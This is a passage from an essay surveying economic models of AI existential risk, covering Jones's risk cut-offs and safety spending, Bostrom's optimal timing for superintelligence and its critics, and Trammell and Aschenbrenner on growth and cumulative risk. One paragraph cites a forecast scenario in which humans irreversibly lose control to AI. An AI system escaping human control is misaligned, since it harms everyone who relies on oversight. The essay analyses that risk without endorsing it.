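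Charles I. Jones rebuilt this model in April 2024, before the journal published it, according to his publication list, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. People in the new version still discount their own later years at the same rate, but society no longer discounts later generations. In a July 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, he put the acceptable risk at about 25 percent, even with no social discounting. A
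 simple calculation gives the same figure. If people discount their own lives at 1 percent a year, a life with 1 percent yearly mortality is worth 1/0.02, or 50 good years, and one with 0.5 percent is worth 1/0.015, or 66.7. Losing a quarter of 66.7 leaves 50, so a 25 percent risk would cancel out the gain from lower mortality.

This surprising result depends on the choice being now or never. If people who refused the AI could halve mortality safely a century later, they would lose a quarter of one century's value by refusing. In a future of a million years, avoiding that loss would justify a risk of only about one in 40,000. The result also assumes that longer lives add to the population. If food or space limited how many people could live at once, longer lives would mean fewer births, and someone who counts only total years of life would see no gain.

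### What the models leave out

Jones does not claim to know whether society should stop developing AI. He notes that safety spending might lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower it further. In his models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people, including Parfit, think extinction is far worse, and Jones accepts that their view could lead to lower cut-offs. Lashkari adds that the models omit catastrophes people would survive, such as the concentration of political and economic power.

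Tom Houlden's Effective Altruism Forum essay, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds two of the missing considerations to the model. It first lets ordinary growth of 2 percent continue whenever the AI is off, and spreads the danger over the years of use. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth while the AI is on and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. When returns to consumption diminished faster, it fell to zero. The gamble had looked better partly because the model compared fast growth with no growth.

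Houlden then considered a six-month pause for safety research, assuming that the AI would bring 30 percent growth at a yearly risk of 1 percent and that the research would cut that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause lowered welfare, because people waited longer for the benefits. It helped only when returns to consumption diminished slowly and either the discount rate was low or the research achieved the larger cut. The largest gain was 3.27 percent, and the losses were around 0.4 percent.

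He also let people choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year they waited. He originally concluded that no pause was worthwhile unless the risk fell quickly and either returns diminished slowly or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he announced an error in his code, which had searched for the best choice only near its starting point. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

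For example, with a coefficient of 2, a discount rate of 2 percent, and a yearly risk that starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth with each year of pause, a pause of about fifteen years gives a total about 1 percent higher than starting at once. The gain is small, but it undermines the idea that cautious people have no reason to want a pause. It depends on the risk falling during those years, and Houlden warns that merely waiting is unlikely to make AI safer.

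### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when people in the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and cut back their activity at a cost of about 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk.

The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, people might reasonably pay around 5 percent of GDP a year to avoid it, provided the spending is effective.

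To allow for the possibility that it doesn't, Jones models a single danger at the end of a period of several years, during which people can spend part of their income on reducing it. If s is the share of income they should spend, then

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure. With that effectiveness, a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

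His full calculation lets the effectiveness of spending vary with the amount spent. In the main case, the danger is ten years away and has a probability of 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people valued one future generation as large as the present one, with each newborn's life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the share would rise to 29.5 percent.

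Other assumptions lower the figure, though it stays above 5 percent of GDP when Jones changes them one at a time. It falls to 8.3 percent if the original risk is 0.5 percent or a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. But it reaches zero if the original risk is 0.1 percent or the money is five times less effective than in the main case, because even the first dollar would then buy too little safety to be worth spending.

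Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran ten million simulations that drew them at random, with a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed a risk of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

These averages shouldn't be used to set a budget. The estimates of what a life is worth rest on a good deal of evidence about small risks, but the figures for effectiveness are guesses, drawn at random from a uniform range that Jones chose, because nobody has measured how much safety a given sum buys. Lashkari points out that the Covid comparison is weak, because people who stayed at home knew what they would gain by it. He also doubts that safety spending is separate from the decision about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the danger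 would also affect development.

The case for spending much more on safety is still strong, because it doesn't depend on figures anywhere near 8 percent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk in October 2025, Jones said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion a year in the United States, about a third of 1 percent of GDP. A column in the Indian newspaper DT Next put actual spending at 0.03 percent of what he had said could be justified. AI companies have too little reason to make up the difference themselves, because most of the people their products might kill are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones suggests that governments might tax specialised AI chips to fund safety research.

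## What do people now alive lose by waiting?

Jones found that people who are already well off should accept far more existential risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. In 2003, Bostrom had raised a related choice between safety and speed for people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he examines that choice for the development of machines far more intelligent than any person.

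Bostrom starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since age and disease will kill nearly all of us within decades.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to develop superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill him, but without it he faces a small risk of death every day, and those risks add up. He could wait for a better surgeon, but he might die while waiting. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than the one some writers make to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can decline to play and be safe.

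The comparison fits some people much better than others. A healthy 20-year-old will also die, but probably not for another sixty years, and a patient with that long left would normally put off a dangerous operation.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half of all people are younger than about 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy when

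(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent.

If success would raise remaining life only to 60 years, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so the limit on x falls to 33 percent. It rises to 67 percent if each of those 60 years would be twice as good as a year today.

Bostrom claims that, on these assumptions, a launch at any risk below 97 percent would raise the average number of years that people now alive can expect to live. He does not claim that anyone should accept such a risk, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A launch at a risk of 96 percent would raise the average from 40 years to 56, even though everyone would almost certainly die on the first day. The test leaves out future generations and the option of launching later, and it treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40.

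The limit applies to the risk that everybody dies. Bostrom adds that a machine with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher. That holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living. A machine that kept people alive in misery would be worse for them than one that killed them, and his models don't include that outcome.

### How long to wait

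The choice is mostly about when to build superintelligence, since even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building it eventually. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and a year of safety work would cut it by a tenth, to 18 percent. The chance of success then rises from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. In Bostrom's model, someone with an average of 40 years left has a one-in-40 chance of dying in any given year, which is also 2.5 percent. Waiting a year therefore roughly breaks even.

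To find the best date exactly, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), p₀ the risk today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Someone who waits t years can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive by the chance of success and by the 1,400 years that success brings. E(t) is largest at

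t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

and if this is negative, people do best to launch at once. For a risk that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, and with p₀ at 20 percent the best wait is 8.1 months. It hardly matters whether they take it, since it adds less than a year to an expectation of 1,120 years.

The table gives the best waits for other cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

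| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10 percent | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Long waits make sense only if the launch is very dangerous and safety work is slow but not useless. If safety work is fast, it is soon finished, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. For a 95 percent risk that falls 1 percent a year, the published table lists a wait of 14.3 years, which is the value for an 80 percent risk. The formula gives 31 years.

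Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021, which balances the risk from superintelligence against the background risk of other catastrophes. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the relative gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1 percent. The individual in Bostrom's model waits only eight months, because individuals have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, far higher than humanity's 0.1 percent chance of extinction.

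However, much of the model's urgency comes from assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 200 million of the eight billion people now alive will die next year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, because most of the deaths will come decades from now. If we put 0.8 percent into the same formula, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the death rate among these people will rise as they age, but it is still years rather than months.

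### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom next assumes that people care less about later years of their own lives. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 further years count as about 33, and 40 further years count as 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much. He then assumes that life after a success would be twice as good as life now, and finally that people are averse to risk. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a risk that falls by a tenth each year. The now-or-never limits follow from the same assumptions.

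| Assumption added | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3 percent discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life twice as good after success | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

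Discounting more than halves the now-or-never limit but adds only about two years to most of these waits. Discounting matters far more if safety work is very slow. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year, it raises the best wait from zero to 142 years.

The prospect of a better life after a successful launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and the discount rate is 3 percent, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34 percent. Discounting makes people care less about living for centuries, which is a reason to wait. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favor launching sooner, because impatient people also want that better life to start soon.

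Bostrom allows for risk aversion, observing that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He uses estimates from health economics, on which doubling someone's discounted years makes them only about 1.7 times as valuable. Even so, people who start from a 50 percent risk should launch once it has fallen to 20.6 percent. If safety work halved the risk every year instead, they should wait until it reached about 4 percent. Whether a one-in-five chance of killing everybody is acceptable therefore depends largely on how fast safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

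### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady pace. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and at 25 percent a year for the next year, which together cut it nearly in half. It then falls at 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and at 2 percent a year after that.

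In one scenario the system is five years away, and the risk falls by a tenth each year until the system arrives. The best pause before launching it is then 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 4.5 years if it is 95 percent. The values that recur in the results, 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, are the points at which progress is assumed to slow down. The finding that a short pause is best therefore depends mostly on the assumed timetable, and would change if rapid progress lasted ten years.

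In the model, it is often better to hurry the system's arrival if people can. In the same scenario, with a 20 percent risk today, the best plan is to skip the five years entirely, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. This brings the launch forward by four years but raises the risk from about 8.2 to 10.5 percent. At present rates, about 250 million people would die in those four years, while the extra risk amounts to some 180 million expected deaths among people now alive. Hurrying is therefore slightly better, but only if the burst of progress would be just as large without five years of groundwork.

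Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly, then being ready to slow down before putting it to full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He also suspects that the period just before launch will be unusually dangerous, since weaker AI might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. That is another reason to keep the pause short.

Using tests to decide when to launch could work better than any date fixed in advance. Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and that seven levels of risk from 1 to 99 percent are equally likely. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk of catastrophe, so a system with an 80 percent risk fails 80 percent of the time. A run of passes therefore makes the highest levels of risk unlikely, but it doesn't show that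 the system is safe. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and leaves the risk slightly higher. People gain in both cases because they can launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad, but they gain nothing if whoever is in charge would launch regardless of the results.

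All this assumes that a single decision-maker can set the launch date, which real governments and companies cannot do. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, into secret programmes, or into the military if the rules exempted national security. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, leaving people no time to adapt. A pause that came too early might look pointless and discredit later warnings. A pause might also never end, either because each new group of leaders preferred to wait a little longer or because the agency that enforced it had become a tyranny.

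The list shows what to guard against, but he gives no probabilities for these failures. Some of them count against the pause he recommends. He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since this would need no new authority and would end when a rival caught up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a developer that wanted to pause for 1.3 years would need its rivals to stop too, just when the prize was closest.

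### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date for the average person is not the best for everyone. For the launch whose risk would fall from 20 to 18 percent in a year, waiting would raise a person's chance of surviving it from 80 to 82 percent, a gain of 2.5 percent. An 85-year-old man with a one-in-ten chance of dying within that year would lose far more than this by waiting. A healthy 20-year-old woman would clearly do better to wait. Her risk of dying this year is already as low as the launch could make it, so she would give up only a year of whatever else superintelligence might bring.

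Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. They have less to lose, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. The average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich one, even though poor countries have younger populations, because lives there are so much shorter. Prioritarians, who think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, should therefore favour an earlier date than people who weigh everyone's interests equally.

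That conclusion assumes that old people count as worse off because they have little time left. Someone could instead count them as better off because they have already had a long life. Bostrom rejects this view with an example. A child of 10 and a woman of 20 both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The child doesn't seem to have the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years.

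Bostrom has a harder time dismissing the view that a human life is complete at about seventy, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living far longer adds little. On this view the young have a great deal to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the frailty and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people still value being alive. It is less helpful to the rest of his case, because patients who won't give up more than a month for excellent health may not want to risk all the time they have left to become young again.

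The poor may not share in the gains either. In the model, everyone gets 1,400 years of life after a success. If the treatments reached only rich countries for the first few decades, many of the poorest people would bear the same risk as everyone else but still die at the usual age.

### Replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the position in Bostrom's paper reckless, and says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which Bostrom makes the bold claim that humanity should hurry but, when challenged, retreats to the modest claim that the paper only works out what follows from a person-affecting view. Häggström also thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the analysis they postpone might come too late.

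A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong similarly predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the restrictions. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. But it may be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks the parts are worth examining separately. That is a fair defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the slogan, since advice to move quickly is about what to do all things considered.

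#### What people care about

Häggström also objects that the models count people's wellbeing and mostly ignore their preferences. He expects that if people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, they would reject the question rather than answer 20 percent, or even 1 percent. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Other readers point out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end.

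Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. This works for people who are already alive. But many people also care about grandchildren who have not been born yet, and no opposite concern offsets this, because no launch can help grandparents who are already dead. Bostrom says the wish for humanity to continue belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had planned to include but then set aside.

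Bostrom's models, like Jones's, also raise a problem of fairness, because a 30 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same in them as the certain death of 30 percent of people. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 2.4 billion people and give everyone else 60 more years instead of 40. It would pass the test because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, but almost anybody would call it mass murder. A defender can reply that a shared gamble is fairer, because everyone faces the same chance of dying and nobody is sacrificed for others. That may be right, but the shared gamble could also end humanity, which killing 30 percent of people probably would not do.

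#### Whether the longer lives will come

Nobody has ever reversed human ageing, and a superintelligence might not manage it either. This doubt makes little difference if we count all years of life equally. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 more years, and that otherwise they live for 40 more. The average is then 176 years, and the now-or-never limit falls only from 97 to 77 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, the limit falls from 44 percent to about 7. Anyone who discounts later years should therefore want good evidence that a superintelligence could reverse ageing before accepting a large risk.

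People might also come to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would be a reason to wait much longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could put off the launch for fifty years, and fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at present rates. But he assigns no probability to such a breakthrough, so his main results assume that there won't be one. He also leaves out cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of one day reviving them. Very few people sign up for it, but those who expect it to work lose less by waiting.

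#### Future people

One critic on the forum compares the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who would kill others to avoid dying himself. He adds that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. With Bostrom's numbers, a now-or-never gamble must have at least a 3 percent chance of success, which rules out the smallest chances. But the critic is right that repeated gambles are dangerous. If each of ten generations accepted a 10 percent risk of extinction for its own benefit, humanity would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving them all.

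Another reader replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. Birth rates show how many children people want to raise, which is a poor guide to whether they would mind if humanity died out.

Even a modest concern for future people changes the best launch date considerably, because the living lose so little by waiting in Bostrom's model. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting ten years instead of eight months reduces their expected remaining life from 1,121 years to 1,023, or about 9 percent, but reduces the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to 7. The longer wait is better if the lives of future generations are together worth more than about 840 years of civilisation at its present size. Someone who expects existential risk to stay at 20 percent per century forever would value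 those lives at only about 400 such years, and should prefer a wait between eight months and ten years. Anyone who sees even a small chance of a long and safe future should prefer to wait the ten years, and probably longer, provided that the risk keeps falling.

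## Does stopping technological development make humanity safer?

In Jones's models, people who refuse a dangerous AI face no risk of extinction, but a real society that gave up invention would still have its nuclear weapons and its knowledge of virology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, claims in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". If he is right, people who put survival first should usually want faster growth, and much of the conflict between survival and growth disappears.

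### State risk and transition risk

Whether stopping helps depends on how much of the danger is state risk, which builds up with time, and how much is transition risk, which comes with each new step. Bostrom drew the distinction in 2014, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to the pace of AI. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but the AI systems already in use remain dangerous.

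The table gives humanity's chance of survival in two hypothetical cases. In the first, humanity has to pass through a level of technology with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year, which normally takes a century. In the second, the danger lies in ten experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone.

| Course | Hazard of 0.2 percent a year | Ten experiments at 2 percent each |
|---|---|---|
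| Normal speed (100 years) | 82% | 82% |
| Double speed (50 years) | 90% | 82% |
| Half speed (200 years) | 67% | 82% |
| Stop for 1,000 years | 14% | 100% |

Speed makes no difference to the experiments, and only refusing them avoids their risk. Stopping is the worst choice in the other case.

People often face both dangers at once. If the ten experiments were the only way out of the dangerous level, refusing them would be safer for about a century. After that, the accumulated state risk would exceed the risk of the experiments. Waiting ten years before starting them would reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 2 percent. But if researchers used those years to cut the risk of each experiment from 2 to 1.5 percent, the chance of surviving both the wait and the experiments would be 84 percent, compared with 82 percent for starting at once.

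### The area under the hazard curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2024) develop the case of state risk into a general model. They plot the hazard rate against time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk, X. The probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making is e^(−X), so survival is possible only if X is finite.

Assume that the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A, and that humanity passes through every level once. One can then add up the area level by level instead of year by year:

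X = ∫ δ(A) × (time spent per unit of technology at A) dA.

Doubling the speed of progress through a range of technology halves the time spent there, and so halves the cumulative hazard from that range, even if the coming levels are more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress may therefore raise the yearly hazard for decades while lowering the total. If the yearly hazard never falls far enough for the total to be finite, catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary burst of speed doesn't change its probability.

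If technological development stopped permanently, the annual risk of catastrophe would stay above zero, making catastrophe certain eventually. Returning to an earlier level of technology does not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster. A boom that soon collapses can also add risk, because it exposes people to a more dangerous level of technology without getting them past it.

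Halting technology does not necessarily stop the rest of society from changing. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum essay, gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power. People still wanted more electricity, so utilities burned more coal where the campaign delayed reactors. *Why safety is not safe* adds that when one civilisation faltered in the past, another carried on, but a worldwide halt might leave nobody outside it to resume development.

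Much of the argument against stopping, however, depends on considering an unlimited span of time. If today's technology carried a hazard of one in 100,000 a year, a society that stopped here would last 100,000 years on average. Catastrophe would be inevitable, but few people would worry about it. A reader in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that humanity may be at the foot of a "risk mountain". If the present risk is low and the peak is high enough, it may be better not to climb.

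Suppose the risk of extinction is now 0.01 percent a year, and that continuing technological development carries a 50 percent risk of extinction but leads to complete safety if humanity survives. A society that stops development has the better chance of being alive at any date in the next 6,900 years. Someone who cares about the next few generations should therefore want to stop, but someone who hopes humanity will last a billion years should want to continue, because a society that stops would survive only 10,000 years on average.

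This argument gives longtermists, who usually side with caution, a reason to want faster technological development. In their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, had already noticed that in one of its graphs faster growth increased the risk over the next hundred years. That objection is serious for anyone who expects the decisive events to happen within a century.

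### Why richer people might buy more safety

Technology seems so far to have raised the danger, so people who expect the hazard curve to fall eventually have to explain why, as the earlier dispute over the "time of perils" showed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that safety is a luxury that people buy more of as they get richer.

In their model, A is also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it, so that

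C = A × x and δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where C is consumption and δ̄ is a constant. The rest of what they could have consumed is the price of safety, whether they pay for pandemic detection or forgo the products of a method they have banned. With α at 1 and β at 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard if people spend all the gain on themselves. If they keep their consumption where it was, x halves, and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was.

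Early on, people are poor and value extra consumption more than extra safety. Later they have most of what they want and their future is worth more, so they start giving up consumption to protect it. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used it to explain why pollution often rises with early industrial growth and falls once a country is rich. Expecting faster growth also makes people more careful before it arrives, because they have a better future to lose.

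In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at about 0.18 percent in roughly 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving from today on is about 65 percent. They chose some of the inputs to produce today's risk and a peak in the near future, so the 65 percent is an illustration, not a forecast. A sudden ten-year leap forward would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year standstill at today's risk would lower it by about the same amount, and a modest improvement in the safety of one dangerous technology could offset that loss.

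In the long run, technology in the simulation grows by 2 percent a year and consumption by 0.8 percent, while the share of potential consumption that people allow themselves shrinks by 1.2 percent a year. After two centuries at those rates, the share would be 9 percent of its starting level. People would still be getting richer, but voters might resent giving up so much to prevent something that had never happened. Even with this sacrifice, the hazard would take about 170 years to halve.

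The result also requires the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, to be above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics. But the studies that Lashkari cited against Jones imply a coefficient between 0.3 and 0.8. In that range, people never buy enough safety to make long-term survival possible. At 0.5, with the simulation's other values, the hazard eventually settles at 0.5 percent a year, which gives civilisation about 200 more years on average. Stopping development when the hazard is 0.1 percent a year would give it 1,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life when the coefficient is below 1.

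Some evidence suggests that societies turn towards safety as they grow. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as an example of this shift, and finds the data consistent with models that include it. However, the history of pollution is only a rough guide to existential risk. People can see smog and measure warming before either becomes unbearable, but voters have no earlier existential catastrophe to learn from.

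### The 2020 model and its critics

In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his model, society divides its workers and scientists between consumption goods and safety goods. The hazard rises with the output of the first and falls with the output of the second. Aschenbrenner warned in the abstract that even a short stagnation could greatly curtail humanity's future. He also acknowledged that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if the danger grew very fast with the size of the economy and research quickly yielded diminishing returns.

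*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* is the last part of a forum series on this model, with criticism by Ben Snodin and advice from Trammell. The model's weak point is a simple formula with fixed exponents, which measure how strongly each kind of output affects the hazard. Nobody knows their values, and they could change. Safety technology that achieves little today might become very powerful, or a new weapon might be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. So even a society that measured the exponents perfectly today could be badly wrong about its prospects.

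The claim that richer people will want to spend more on preserving their future depends much less on the formula, as does an argument for growth under uncertainty. Suppose growth either always lowers existential risk or always raises it, nobody knows which, and growth will continue anyway. Then one might as well speed it up, because if growth raises the risk, humanity is doomed whatever happens. But that conclusion depends on all doomed worlds being equally bad, and a civilisation with 2,000 years left is better off than one with 200.

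According to *Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he considered the 2020 model the best argument that risk will fall. But he thought the most worrying dangers came from technology, not consumption, so a society could restrain its consumption and still be in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model withstands this criticism, because in it better technology raises the hazard directly.

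That answers half of the objection. The newer model still depends on people being able to make themselves safe by giving up consumption, which requires β to be larger than α. Otherwise, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass and a battery, as in Bostrom's example, giving up consumption might not help much.

### When protection takes time of its own

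All these results apply when everything speeds up together, including whatever keeps people safe. Suppose instead that governments will take 30 years to agree on how to control a dangerous technology, no matter how fast technology advances, and that it carries a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe until they do. If the technology arrives in 10 years, people face the danger for 20 years and have an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If it arrives in 20 years, the chance is about 10 percent.

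Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical counterexample in which stopping technology is the safest course, because safety keeps improving without it. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time, and protective measures multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2) whatever happens to technology. The hazard at time t is then (1 + t)^(k − 2), which adds up over all time to 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and to infinity otherwise. If the hazard is scaled down to a tenth of this, the chance of survival is 90 percent when technology stands still (k = 0), 82 percent when k is 0.5, and 37 percent when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the chance is zero.

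Whether stopping technological development makes humanity safer depends partly on which protections improve with time alone and which need further technological progress. Treaties and trust between governments probably depend largely on time, while vaccines depend on the general state of biology. AI safety research seems to need both, since researchers need advanced systems and time to study them.

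Gan's scenario shows how much extra time could help if safety research were productive. Gan adapts an example from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all mental tasks in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. In Gan's alternative, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, after a year's delay it can keep the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work.

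The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet Gan's limits on monthly danger and delay. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity. If it is lower, the plan breaks one of the limits, and if research achieves nothing, the company has only waited. The example shows that a delay can greatly reduce risk when people use it for protection, but a general slowdown would not ensure that they do.

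### When speed is itself dangerous

Faster development may also make each step riskier. A laboratory racing its competitors might skip tests, and a society that makes ten discoveries at once cannot learn from the first before trying the second. If doubling the speed of development quadruples the yearly hazard, the transition takes half as long but carries twice the total risk.

Safety policy can offset this, because greater danger gives people a reason to spend more on protection. In the 2024 draft, once society has started this spending, faster progress lowers total transition risk unless the hazard rises extremely steeply with speed. But the model assumes that one safety effort protects against every experiment under way. That is true of monitoring waste water for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that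 this part of their work is not a thorough study of transition risk, and that the effect of speed on that risk remains ambiguous.

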